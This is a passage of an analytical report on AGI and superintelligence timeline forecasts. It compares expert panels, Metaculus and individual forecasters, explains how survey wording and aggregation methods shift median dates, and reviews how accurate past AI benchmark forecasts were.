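The median expert gave an 80% chance that a majority will agree AGI exists before 2100. Assuming that happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. To get overall probabilities, we multiply each conditional figure by 80%:

| By | If AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | about 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | about 40% |
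| 2065 | 75% | about 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (50% divided by 80%). That is halfway between the 2050 and 2065 points, or around 2057. The experts' forecasts therefore imply an even chance of AGI about seven years later than the institute's headline median of 2050.

This conversion is approximate, because multiplying two medians doesn't always give the median of the products. Suppose three experts give AGI a 95%, 80% and 50% chance of arriving before 2100. Assuming it arrives by then, they give it a 30%, 70% and 50% chance of arriving by 2050. Multiplying the medians, 80% and 50%, gives 40%. But the experts' overall chances for 2050 are 28.5%, 56% and 25%, whose median is 28.5%. Multiplying the medians gives the exact answer when the experts rank in the same order on both questions. People who are confident that AGI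 will arrive probably also tend to expect it early, so the real error may be small.

The converted figures imply a yearly chance of AGI of about 1.6% until 2039, 2.6% from then until 2050, 2.7% until 2065 and 2.0% for the rest of the century. The argument from slowing growth in computing instead implies that the yearly chance is highest in the next few years. LEAP reports no AGI figure for 2030, but a constant 1.6% a year would give about a 7% chance by the end of 2030.

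Experts also disagree a lot, which the medians don't show. Murphy and colleagues found that, across LEAP's questions, about half of the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts and about half from each expert's own uncertainty. If the same is true of the AGI question, and the quartiles describe a typical expert's own uncertainty, combining everyone's forecasts would widen the range between the quartiles from 26 years to about 37.

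Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, with a median arrival date of 2047 if it does arrive before then. That means about a 40% chance by 2047, so they expect AGI only slightly earlier than the experts do.

### The panel's nearer forecasts

Wave 8 respondents also forecast when AI would achieve 80% success on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median expert gave a 50% chance by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028, and the public by 2037. All three dates now look late, because the best models' 80% time horizon was about three hours in September 2026. Eight hours is 1.4 doublings further, which AI would reach in mid-2027 at the old doubling time of seven months. The doubling time would have to lengthen to more than two years for AI to take until 2030.

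Forecasters also predicted the longest time horizon at 80% success that any AI model would reach by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey launched, and the median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, within three weeks of the launch and three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model. This roughly doubled the record and exceeded the public's median forecast for the end of the year.

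LEAP repeated a question from its first wave, in summer 2025, about AI's impact on society by 2040. The question uses the statistician Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, on which credit cards rank at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' mean expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's mean barely changed, from 7.18 to 7.25.

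These shifts are small. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% raised it by more than a level, and 11% lowered it by more than a level. The change is easier to see in the level each person considered most likely. The share of experts who chose level 8 grew from 38% to 53%, and the superforecasters' most common choice moved from 7 to 8.

In Wave 8, experts gave an average 35% chance that AI will reach level 9 or 10 by 2040, well above the 20% their AGI answers imply for 2039. One reason may be that a few very high answers raise an average but not a median. Some experts may also think that AI could matter as much as agriculture did without meeting the panel's strict definition of AGI.

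Wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June, collected no new AGI dates, but one of its questions is relevant to the AGI forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert put the chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union will restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds at 25% by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. A system that a government keeps off the market cannot meet LEAP's requirement of commercial availability, even if it can do everything else in the definition.

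### Metaculus

Metaculus combines predictions from anyone who chooses to take part, whether or not they are AI experts. Between July and October 2026, its median date for the first general AI system was 8 November 2030. The community gave a 25% chance that one would arrive by March 2028 and a 75% chance by October 2036. About 1,900 people had contributed.

According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, the Metaculus question requires a single system to pass a Turing test, in which it convinces human judges that it is a person, show robotic skills, and score highly on tests of general knowledge and programming. An AI could automate most office work but fail the robotics requirement, or pass every test but lack the independence to replace an employee. Metaculus's 2030 and LEAP's 2057 are therefore dates for different events, although the definitions alone probably don't explain all of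 the 27-year gap.

For a "weakly general" system, which has to pass easier tests, the median was September 2027, and the middle half of forecasts ran from September 2026 to November 2029. The median forecast for the time from such a system to superintelligence was 28.1 months, with a range of 8 to 117 months. Adding the two medians gives January 2030, ten months before the median for the supposedly less capable general AI system. This order may be an artifact, since medians do not add exactly and only 357 people answered the superintelligence question. It could also be partly real, because a superintelligence might at first lack the robotic skills that the general AI question requires.

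The median forecast on the Metaculus question *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) has moved back and forth. It was April 2030 in February 2025, April 2033 a year later (according to a copy of the page that Longterm Wiki saved), and late 2030 again by the second half of 2026. Forecasts can differ between questions about as much as the forecast on one question changes in a year. In December 2025, about two months before the Metaculus median was 2033, the AI Futures Project cited a combination of questions from Metaculus and Manifold, another prediction site, that gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2030.

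### Christiano's one in three

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and helped invent training AI on human feedback, told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that there was "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within one year on the current path. He recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking as a private citizen. By superintelligence he means AI that is much better than humans at almost everything and that people would have very little chance of competing with or controlling. Patel's summary describes it as powerful enough to overthrow the government.

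The estimate holds only if nobody slows development. Given a 30% chance of a slowdown long enough to rule out superintelligence within the year, it falls to about 23%. This forecast of when superintelligence will arrive is separate from Christiano's estimate of the risk that AI takes over. He puts that risk nearer 10% than 1% for the next year, and significantly higher if developers go ahead at full speed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarises Christiano's view as a 50% chance of disaster if developers press ahead as fast as they can.

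### Erdil and Kokotajlo

In a debate on 27 November, Ege Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo disagreed about how likely AI is to set off an intelligence explosion by improving its own software, even with a fixed amount of computing power. Erdil said this might mean ten years of progress in six months. Patel, introducing the debate, put Erdil's probability of an explosion that produces AI better than any human expert at around 20% before 2029, but Erdil himself said 10–20% over the next three years. These estimates differ more than they seem to, because a 20% chance before 2029 implies a yearly chance of about 10%, while Erdil's own range implies 3.5% to 7%.

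Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. An intelligence explosion in the next three years would presumably bring full automation soon afterwards, so the 50% chance of full automation by 2040 should already include that scenario. The remaining 30 to 40 percentage points, roughly, are for full automation by 2040 without an explosion in the next three years. Erdil still expects progress to continue, and predicts that in 2027 AI systems will be able to control robots to do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed.

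Kokotajlo puts the chance of the explosion above 50%. He also thinks AI companies are slightly more likely than not to automate the whole research process in 2027, though he says it could be 2028 or 2029. Patel summarizes him less cautiously, as expecting superintelligence in 2027. Automated research might not lead to an explosion, so Kokotajlo must put the chance of automation by the end of 2028 much higher than 50%. For example, if he thinks an explosion would quickly follow automation in 70% of cases, he must put the chance of automation at 71% or more (50% divided by 70%).

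Patel reports that both men consider the gap between their probabilities fairly small. Erdil's upper figure is 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and Kokotajlo's probability is at least 50%, or 1 to 1. Erdil would move from 20% to 50% if he saw evidence that is four times as likely if an explosion is coming as if one is not. Starting from 10%, he would need evidence that is nine times as likely.

### Patel's change of mind

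In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and considers 2027 plausible. He expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months. Earlier in 2026, he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. The essay gives no probability for any of these dates.

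One reason for the change is how much AI companies now use their own models. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. At OpenAI, the top tenth of AI users among researchers went from using about $1,000 worth of internal coding agents a day at the start of the summer to more than $7,000 by the end of August. These numbers show that the way research is done is changing rapidly, but spending on agents doesn't measure how much faster the research went.

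Patel's other main reason is AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023 leading models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In autumn 2026, AI solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a short list of famous problems, in 88 hours. Much of the recent progress has come from persistent searching and from combining ideas from different fields, and Patel thinks these strengths matter even more in AI research than in mathematics. The essay's example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which was published in 2017. Years earlier, researchers had found that a technique called attention could carry information across long texts and make training easier to run in parallel. On this view, someone could have combined these findings about two years sooner.

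Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem without those abilities, and that AI companies care whether a method works, not about theory for its own sake. The reply is persuasive about the value of searching through known ideas. But in Epoch AI's October test, newer models struggled even to make a published training method work, and Patel's argument depends on models doing this kind of task well.

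Answering critics later in November, Patel agreed that current models lack basic learning abilities and that this limits their productivity. Patel does not claim that these models could already do everyone's job. The 2030 forecast therefore depends on automated research fixing such weaknesses quickly.

### Company leaders

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, brought his date for AGI forward during 2026. In June he expected it around 2030, plus or minus a year, according to InternetUA's *AGI може з’явитися до 2030 року* (2026). By October he had told *The Wall Street Journal Magazine* that it could arrive by 2028, or perhaps 2029, according to 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026). He defines AGI as human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, according to Kanchwala's *'It's Soon'* (2026). This definition sets no cost limit and doesn't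 require AI to beat strong professionals in every occupation, so it is probably easier to meet than LEAP's.

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project reported that the most bullish people at Anthropic and OpenAI were naming 2027 and 2028. But FutureSearch, which tracks prominent forecasters' AGI dates, found that Anthropic's Dario Amodei moved his date later between 2025 and 2026, as did the Metaculus community and the forecaster Peter Wildeford. The tracker's author acknowledges that some of these people's definitions of AGI only loosely match the one the tracker uses.

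None of these dates from company leaders comes with a probability. A leader who says AGI could arrive by 2028 might mean a 20% chance or a 60% chance, so the statement cannot be compared directly with the forecasts from LEAP or Metaculus. Leaders can see unreleased models, which gives their statements some weight, but they also benefit when investors and recruits believe AGI is close.

### The forecasts side by side

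Todd's rough odds from October and the AI Futures Project's November range for top-expert-dominating AI also belong in the comparison. Empty cells mean the forecaster gave no condition or no number. The LEAP figures for AGI between 2039 and 2065 are the converted ones.

| Forecaster | Date in 2026 | Event | Condition | By about 2030 | By about 2040 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | April–May | Majority of panel agrees AGI exists | | | 20% by 2039 | 40% by 2050, 60% by 2065, 80% before 2100 |
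| LEAP superforecasters | April–May | Majority of panel agrees AGI exists | | | | 40% by 2047, 80% before 2100 |
| LEAP experts | April–May | Eight-hour software tasks at 80% success | | 50% by 2030 | | |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May | Eight-hour software tasks at 80% success | | 50% by 2028 | | |
| Metaculus | July–October | First weakly general AI system | | 50% by September 2027, 75% by November 2029 | | |
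| Metaculus | July–October | First general AI system | | 25% by March 2028, 50% by November 2030 | 75% by October 2036 | |
| Todd | October | Transformative AI | No major pause | 40% within a few years | 70% before 2036 | |
| Hassabis | October | AGI, possibly by 2028 or 2029 | | | | |
| Lifland and colleagues | 10 November | Top-expert-dominating AI | No substantial deliberate slowdown | 35–65% before 2028 | | |
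| Patel | 13 November | AI as good as the best experts in every field, expected by 2030 | | | | |
| Christiano | 16 November | Superintelligence | No slowdown | About 33% within a year | | |
| Erdil | 27 November | Software-driven intelligence explosion | | 10–20% within three years | | |
| Erdil | 27 November | Full automation | | | 50% by 2040 | |
| Kokotajlo | 27 November | Software-driven intelligence explosion | | Over 50% before 2029 | | |
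| Kokotajlo | 27 November | Fully automated AI research | | Just over 50% by the end of 2027 | | |

These rows cover different events, so their average would not be a meaningful forecast. Mowshowitz points out that people use the word "timelines" for the time until AI has a certain capability, until it has some effect on the physical world, or until humans can no longer change the outcome. Even among the rows about capability, some cover performance on tests of software skill and others cover the arrival of systems that could replace every expert.

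The forecasts of superintelligence by Christiano, Kokotajlo and Erdil are the easiest to compare. Christiano's implies a yearly chance of about 33%, assuming no slowdown, and Kokotajlo's implies at least 28%. Erdil's yearly chance is 3.5% to 7%. All three have seen the same public evidence, but they differ mainly on how far automated research could go without much more computing power.

Most of the gap between LEAP and the AI Futures Project probably reflects real disagreement about AI progress. The AI Futures Project forecasts AI that outperforms top experts at virtually every mental task. Such AI would also outperform a 90th-percentile professional, so it should arrive no earlier than AI with the abilities in LEAP's definition. Yet the AI Futures Project gives it at least a 35% chance before 2028, while the LEAP experts' answers imply only about 7% for AGI by the end of 2030. LEAP's rules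 on price, public release and voting could add some years, and the AI Futures Project assumes that nobody deliberately slows development, but these differences are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

The forecasters agree more about the long run. LEAP's experts and superforecasters think AGI is likely this century, and Erdil, the most sceptical of the November forecasters, considers full automation by 2040 as likely as not. None of the forecasters treats a date before 2030 as certain, but in all the November forecasts superintelligence by then is more than a remote possibility. Patel reports that Erdil and Kokotajlo both think society needs a serious plan for it.

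The forecasts from LEAP, Metaculus, Todd and Hassabis all predate METR's November report. LEAP's are the most out of date. In its 2025 results, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, and AI solved one the following year. Experts who expected this to take much longer have a reason to move their AGI dates earlier, although one early success does not discredit the panel.

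The forecasts made after the report have a different weakness, because they come from a handful of people who chose to speak publicly. People who changed their minds after reading the report are more likely to publish a new forecast than readers who didn't, and Mowshowitz notes that many sceptics remain. The November forecasts therefore show how much the evidence changed the views of some of the people who follow AI most closely, but they may overstate how much it has changed the views of experts in general.

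## Why do long-run forecasts differ by decades?

Long-run forecasts differ partly because people hold different beliefs about AI, and partly because of how surveys word their questions and how analysts combine the answers. AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, has asked nearly the same question in several forms, so its results show how much the form affects the answers.

### Every task or every occupation

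In autumn 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at six leading AI venues. Grace and colleagues report a median year of 2047 for high-level machine intelligence, which covers every task, and 2116 for full automation of labour, which covers every occupation. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation, yet the two forecasts are 69 years apart. The 2016 and 2022 surveys also found gaps of more than sixty years.

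One difference is that only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. This is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The pooled answers gave a 50% chance for every task by 2047, but only a 20% chance for every occupation by 2051. If both questions describe the same event, respondents would have to expect, with about 60% probability, a disruption severe enough to delay AI beyond 2051:

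(1 − 0.6) × 50% = 20%

Few AI researchers are likely to be that pessimistic about science.

Earlier questions may also have affected the forecasts. Before estimating a date for full automation, respondents estimated when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and named an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about hard cases may have led them to give later dates. They most often named jobs in computing and mathematics (91 respondents), followed by the sciences (77) and healthcare (56). Some of those people would probably choose differently after AI's progress in coding and mathematics in 2026.

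Respondents may also have read "occupation" as including physical work, or thought about when employers would actually replace people. The survey's instructions were to consider only feasibility, but this is easy to miss. Even Sarma and colleagues, in their review for RAND, describe full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment.

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median date for every task moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047, and the median date for every occupation moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116. In the previous six years, the date for every task had moved by only one year. The 2023 survey covered more venues than the earlier ones, but Grace and colleagues found that this made no notable difference.

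Forecasts for specific abilities changed much less. On 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys, the date moved one year earlier on average, though it moved later for 11 of them. Distant medians are more volatile because a low yearly chance takes a long time to add up to 50%. If the yearly chance is constant, a median 142 years away implies 0.49% a year, and a median 93 years away implies 0.74%. An increase of a quarter of a percentage point was therefore enough to move the date for full automation by 48 years.

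According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* about the survey, a fourth round followed in 2024. The 2023 medians show what researchers thought before reasoning models and useful coding agents existed, so they should not be quoted as current opinion.

### Naming a year or naming a probability

The 2023 survey asked half of its respondents for years and the other half for probabilities. Adamczewski lists the median answer to each question:

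| What respondents gave | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | Not asked |
| Chance within 50 years | Not asked | 10% |

On the question of when AI could do every task, the typical respondent who named a year put the 50% point 20 years away, while the typical respondent who named a probability put it 40 years away. In Grace and colleagues' combined curves, the figures are 17 and 34 years. The form of the question alone doubles the forecast wait. Asking about occupations instead of tasks widens the gap further, so the typical 50% date ranges from 2043 to well after 2073, depending on which questions a researcher happened to receive.

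Nobody knows which form gives more accurate answers, so Grace and colleagues weight them equally. Either form could bias the answers. People asked for the year by which an event has a 90% chance of happening have to assume that such a year exists, which may make the event seem more certain than it otherwise would. People asked for the probability of the event within 10, 20 and 40 years may take those time spans as a hint about the reasonable range.

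Comparing two surveys that use different forms is therefore risky, because the form alone could account for a ten-year shift between them. The 13-year shift is more reliable because both surveys used both forms, and even the later of the two 2023 figures was earlier than the combined 2022 figure.

### From three points to one curve

Each respondent gave only three pairs of years and probabilities, and analysts have to combine thousands of these pairs into one curve. Grace and colleagues first fitted a gamma distribution to each person's answers. A gamma distribution is a smooth curve with two adjustable parameters, so it can pass exactly through two points but usually not three.

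Adamczewski found that the fitting method sometimes matched two of the points and practically ignored the third. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. The method minimised the squared difference between probabilities, and by that measure 99.98% is no worse than 80%, since both are about ten points away from 90%. But 99.98% leaves only one chance in 5,000 that the event takes longer, where the respondent had left one in ten. A better measure for this purpose is the log loss, where p is the respondent's probability and q is the curve's:

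−[p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q)]

For p = 90%, moving q to 99.98% raises the log loss about fourteen times as much as moving it to 80%. Adamczewski also tried more flexible curves that pass through all three points. Neither change affected the combined result much, because most of the original fits were acceptable.

The method of combining people's curves matters far more. Grace and colleagues took the mean of everyone's probabilities for each year, while Adamczewski took the median. Suppose three people give a 2%, 10% and 90% chance by 2060. The mean is 34% and the median is 10%. If they give 30%, 95% and 100% by 2150, the mean is 75% and the median is 95%. The mean is higher in the early years because a few people expect AI soon, and lower in the later years because a few people doubt it will arrive even by then. Taking the mean therefore spreads the combined forecast over a wider range of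 years.

Adamczewski compares three versions of the 2023 results:

| Question | Method | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | Mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Every occupation | Mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both combined | Median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(The published median for every occupation was 2116, so this reconstruction differs slightly.)

The year 2843 is when the mean forecast reaches an 80% chance of full automation, not when a typical researcher expects it. Respondents split into two large groups, one that thought full automation by 2100 nearly certain and one that thought it nearly impossible. The mean cannot reach 80% while more than a fifth of respondents give a chance near zero, however confident everyone else is. The 80% date therefore depends on how the curves fitted to the most doubtful respondents' answers behave centuries from now, a period the survey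 never asked them about.

Averaging the years themselves would be worse. Among people who named a year for a 50% chance of full automation, the median answer was 70 years, but the mean was about 784,000 years because a few answers were enormous. The median avoids this problem and gives the same curve whether analysts apply it to years or to probabilities.

Another option is the geometric mean of the odds, which gives more weight to extreme answers. The ordinary average of 1% and 10% is 5.5%, and replacing the 1% with 0.1% lowers it only to 5.05%. With the geometric mean of odds, the same replacement lowers the result from 3.2% to 1.0%. But many respondents answered exactly 0% or 100%, and a single such answer forces the result to that value. Analysts can cap the extreme answers, but the result then depends heavily on where they set the cap.

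Adamczewski has very low confidence that the median is better than the mean, so the choice between them is largely a matter of convention. Combining the results for tasks and occupations is also debatable, but it counters selective quotation. In a small sample of papers, seven cited at least one of the two results. Six of those gave only the date for tasks, and none gave only the date for occupations.

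Charts of the survey can also make researchers seem to agree more than they do. The narrow band around Grace and colleagues' published curve shows how precisely the survey measured the average. The band narrowed in 2023 because the sample was larger, but individual opinions remained far apart. Adamczewski's combined curve reaches 80% in 2103, but the middle half of respondents gave answers from 25% to 100% for that year.

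### Votes reported as probabilities

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's first report originally stated that the average expert gave rapid AI progress by 2030 a 23% chance and slow progress a 28% chance. These figures were predicted shares of panel votes rather than probabilities, and the corrected report states that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

A predicted share can be very different from a probability. An expert might be certain that AI in 2030 will fall between the moderate and rapid scenarios, and that the panel will split 60% to 40% in favor of the moderate one. That expert should answer 40% for the rapid scenario, despite seeing no chance that most of the panel will choose it.

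An expert might give a 51% chance to an intelligence explosion and a 49% chance to hardly any progress. In either case, the panel would vote almost unanimously for the scenario that happened. The most likely vote share for the rapid scenario is therefore about 100%, while the average share across the two outcomes is about 51%. The question did not make clear which figure to give. The panel's organisers asked for predicted votes because they can later reward accurate answers to a question that has no objective test.

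People also interpret the scenarios very differently. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours. One critic called that nearly AGI, while one of the survey's authors mentioned respondents who believed AI had already reached that level in 2025.

### Uncertainty within people and between people

Some forecasts would still differ even if the questions were better. Analysts can measure how much of the remaining spread is disagreement by separating each person's own uncertainty from the differences between people. Suppose two forecasters' central estimates of economic growth are 2 percentage points apart, and each estimate has a standard deviation of 3 points. Each forecaster's own variance is 9 and the variance between their central estimates is 1, so 90% of the total variance comes from the forecasters' own uncertainty.

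Karger and colleagues, a team led by the Forecasting Research Institute and the Chicago Federal Reserve, surveyed economists and AI experts and split the variance in their forecasts into differences between people and uncertainty within each person's own forecast. The table shows the share that came from differences between people.

| Forecast | For 2030 | For 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Economic growth | 16% | 27% |
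| Share of adults in the labour force | 14% | 52% |
| Median household income | 9% | 33% |
| Unemployment | 15% | 28% |
| Wealth inequality | 16% | 19% |

Disagreement between people accounts for a larger share of the variance in forecasts for 2050 than for 2030 on all five measures. For 2030, everyone can start from the same current figures and knows they will not change very much. Different theories of how AI affects work imply very different outcomes by 2050. Among AI experts, the share was highest for the labour force in 2050, at 62%, compared with 26% among superforecasters. These estimates come from a few dozen people in each group, so the percentages are rough.

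Karger and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement in experts' forecasts of economic growth in 2050 to AI's effects rather than its pace, because whether the rapid scenario comes true explained only about 5% of the variance. However, that scenario describes AI in 2030, so two experts who agree about 2030 but disagree about how AI will improve over the following twenty years would count as disagreeing about its effects. The analysis also groups the slow and moderate scenarios together. It is good evidence about forecasts of the economy, but it cannot show how much of the spread in AGI dates comes from disagreement between people.

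AI researchers may not realise how much their forecasts differ. In the 2023 survey, among people who named a year by which they saw a 50% chance of machines doing every task, the middle 70% of answers ranged from 7 to 50 years away. Yet of those asked how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher, only 10% answered "a lot", and 44% answered "not much".

Forecasts also depend on which experts are asked. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected such machines 11 years earlier than others did. In February 2026, the median economist on the expert panel gave Karger and colleagues' rapid scenario a 20% chance, twice as high as the median economist in the original survey. The panel answered slightly later on average, so its members may have seen newer evidence, or the two groups may have held different views.

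### Disagreements that a shared definition does not settle

In a review of existing forecasts, Sarma and colleagues say that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and see the same data still reach very different conclusions. They also cite a tournament in which superforecasters and specialists disagreed substantially even after debating AI risks for months. Language models drafted most of the review, and researchers checked it.

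Other groups differ even when they answer the same question. In the pilot study described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI forecasting specialists gave a median 20% chance that six years of AI progress would soon happen in two, compared with 8% among superforecasters. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at leading companies. Company researchers see more of the newest systems, and they may have chosen their jobs because they already expected rapid progress.

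Sarma and colleagues group the main views by the dates they imply:

| View | Main belief | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling is enough | More computing and small improvements to current methods will produce AGI | Late 2020s to early 2030s |
| Some new ideas needed | Current methods need specific innovations | Mid-2030s to 2040s |
| New foundations needed | Deep learning has fundamental limits | 2050s or later |
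| Slow economic change | AI may become very capable soon, but the economy will adapt slowly | Economic transformation in the 2040s or later |

The first three views differ on whether current methods can lead to AGI. Supporters of scaling point out that models have improved predictably as developers increased computation over several orders of magnitude. Critics such as the AI researcher Yann LeCun argue that language models lack an internal model of the world and cannot plan properly. Some critics go further and argue that current AI also cannot invent the methods that would replace it, so progress must wait until people invent them.

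AI's 2026 solutions to open mathematical problems do not settle this stronger criticism. Epoch AI's October test, in which models failed to match a training method that people recently developed, is more relevant. The models may have failed because they need somewhat more skill, or because they lack something that more training of the same kind will not provide. People who choose different explanations will give dates decades apart, even if they agree on what AGI means and what AI can do today.

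How fast AI will change the economy is harder to settle with current data. Sceptics predict slow productivity growth, but growth was also slow in the early years of electricity, because companies had to reorganise before they benefited. People's own impressions are also unreliable. In a trial by METR, experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish their work when they used the AI tools of early 2025, but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. People who expect rapid change argue that evidence like this will stop being relevant once AI can solve the problems that delay its own adoption.

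Forecasters also disagree about how quickly AI would improve after reaching human level. They call this period "takeoff", but define the term differently. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls takeoff fast if AI goes from human level to superintelligence in minutes to days. Christiano calls it slow if the world economy doubles in four years before it first doubles in one. If a company kept a rapidly improving system to itself, takeoff could be fast by Bostrom's definition before the economy had changed much.

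Under either definition, people who expect automated research to run into limits on computing, data or new ideas think a decade or more could pass between fully automated AI research and superintelligence. Sarma and colleagues consider the share of AI research that AI does by itself the most direct evidence, but warn that this share could have to rise just to keep progress at its present speed. AI companies have the best data on this. Sarma and colleagues recommend that they share it with regulators or independent evaluators, as Anthropic did in part when it let METR study its research later that year.

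## How accurate have short-range and long-range AI forecasts been?

When experts disagree by decades, readers can check how their earlier forecasts turned out. Most AI forecasts that can be checked so far covered only one to three years, and most of those about capabilities were too low. Forecasts for ten years or more are harder to check because few were precise or included probabilities. Most forecasts of when AGI will arrive can't be checked yet.

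### The 2022 forecasting tournament

In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 169 superforecasters and specialists about threats to humanity, including AI. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to the results AI achieved:

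| Result | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The specialists gave these four results an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters gave them 9.7%. If the results were independent, the specialists' probabilities would imply about a 1 in 500 chance of all four happening, and the superforecasters' about 1 in 32,000, so the evidence would favour the specialists by about 65 to 1. But a single speed-up in AI progress could have caused all four, so together they may be little stronger as evidence than a single result, which would favour the specialists by between two and four to one.

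Across all 38 questions, the specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups did much better than members of the public, but they did not beat either of two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was no evidence that the median beat extending the trend. This supports using trends as a starting point, although the simple rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events or quantities that change slowly.

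Participants overestimated progress on two climate technologies. They expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes (superforecasters) or 0.60 million tonnes (specialists) of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. They also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram, but it cost $7.50. Their underestimates on AI benchmarks therefore do not reflect a general tendency to expect too little progress.

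### Forecasts made in 2025 and 2026

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has made the same kind of error on newer tests. The table shows some of the results from *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), which compares the panel's forecasts, including those Todd made as a member, with the outcomes.

| Forecaster | Date made | Forecast | Outcome | Size of the miss |
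|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel's median expert | Late 2025 | 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 | 39 points, a year early |
| Todd | Late 2025 | 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 | 30 points, a year early |
| Todd | 2025 | 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 | 62 points, three months early |
| Most panellists | 2025 | AI assists with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025 | 5.7% | 1.7 points |

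The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of hard programming problems, to reach only 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score at about the time the survey closed, in December 2025. The test's small size explains part of the surprise. According to a comment on the institute's post, the hard set had 15 problems, and the best models had each solved only one when the question was written. The experts' forecast of 14% was therefore about double the best score, but GPT-5.2 solved five problems. With so few problems, chance alone can easily move a score by 13 points, but it is unlikely to move one by 39.

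Todd's error on FrontierMath was larger than it looks in percentage points, because the odds at 94% are 33 times the odds at 32%. On LiveCodeBench Pro, the odds were about seven times higher than the median expert expected. The panel's other members were generally less optimistic than Todd about FrontierMath. Only 23% of experts and 6% of the public predicted that AI would saturate the benchmark by the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

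Todd gives two reasons for underestimating the pace of progress. In early 2025, nobody could tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also judged gains in plain percentages, which made early progress look small. Todd had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and reports more accurate forecasts since then.

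Revenue forecasts were also too low, but by less. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd's median forecast for the leading companies, $225 billion by the end of the year, may turn out too high.

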